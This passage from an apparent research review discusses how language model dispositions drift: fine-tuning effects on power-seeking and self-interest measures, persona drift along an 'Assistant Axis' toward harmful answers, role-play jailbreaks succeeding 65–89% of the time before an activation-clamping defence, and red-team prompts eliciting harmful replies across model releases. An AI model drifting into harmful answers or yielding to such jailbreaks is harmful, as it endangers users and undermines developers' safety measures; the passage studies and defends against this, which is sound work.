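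The experiments probably also measured different stages of training. Elcock and colleagues' supervised runs lasted 351 or 420 steps. At their learning rate for mathematics, 0.00002, a weight can move about 0.007 in 351 steps if it always moves in the same direction, but only about 0.0004 if it moves at random. Most of the change should therefore have come from steady gradients, which quickly suppressed behaviour in the grammar, and little from the accumulated noise that later destroyed representations. However, the small bilingual model began to lose its French representations after only about 100 steps, so the number of steps isn't enough to confirm this. Training models like Elcock and colleagues' for much longer and fitting new probes to them along the way would show whether the information eventually disappears too.

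Even in the short runs, representations and behaviour did not always change together. When a tendency partly recovered, the model's overall activity kept moving away from its starting point, so the behaviour must have recovered without a return to the old representation. Conversely, Kaplan found that training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful advice then added, but did not make the model less aligned on the self-interest questions. Rao and colleagues likewise found that changes in the representations they tracked did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. A large internal change is a good reason to test a model, but determining whether the change is harmful requires comparing it with the effect of equally long training on harmless data.

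### Dispositions that shift within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay frozen during a conversation, so its parametric stability is perfect. Its behaviour can still change from one turn to the next, because everything said so far is part of its input. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded each model's activity while it played up to 275 characters, such as a pirate or a reviewer, and while it answered as its usual self. The difference between its usual activity and the average for the characters gave them a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and they could track the model's position along it during a conversation.

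Other language models played the user in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual assistant character when they helped with programming or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI. Models that were further away after one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant character, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers.

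This "persona drift", as Lu and colleagues call it, differs from drift in the brain. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The position therefore depends mainly on the current input and need not build up over time. The same weights given the same conversation would produce the same probabilities as before, so the function has not changed. The conversations show that the disposition never covered all the situations it was meant to cover.

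Values set by a prompt can fade as well. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed a model in the first turn to express strong benevolence, or its opposite, and gave no further instructions. Over 100 turns, the model's answers moved gradually towards neutral in both cases. *Model vs. User* (2026) found a similar decline without any such instruction. The model expressed its own values strongly in the first turn, then more mildly and closer to the user's. But a long context does not always have this effect. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers into the conversation as if Qwen had written them. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score stayed within one point of its score after 100 correct answers, though it failed to finish answering 55 of 790 questions.

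Since the weights aren't changing, protecting them can't help, but one can constrain the activity. Lu and colleagues did this with the rule

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the activity in a layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activity lies at 3, the rule moves it up to 5, and if the activity lies at 7, it stays there. Applied to several layers of two of the models, this reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Si and Qin's anchor, which held a network's code still in every direction, had made new tasks harder to learn. This rule limits a single direction and leaves the rest of the activity free. It is far from complete protection, because without it such jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time.

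### Comparing successive releases

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's weights or internal activity, so they can measure only its functional stability. A new release may also have a different size or architecture, which makes it impossible to match its weights one by one with the old ones.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave two generations of models from four companies the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. People who didn't know which model had answered rated the harmfulness of each reply. The prompts succeeded more often with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and more often with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the Claude models were the safest in both generations. They succeeded less often with the newer of two Pixtral models. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the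 size of these changes, so only the directions are informative.

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmlessness, so part of the apparent decline may come from a decision to make the models more helpful, and the prompts don't measure how much more helpful they became. Each model answered each prompt only once, so there is no null test of how much its answers vary by chance. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what caused the changes.

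A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In a test cited by Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same long conversations with ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The provider may have replaced the weights, changed a hidden instruction or added a filter, but users cannot tell which from the answers alone.
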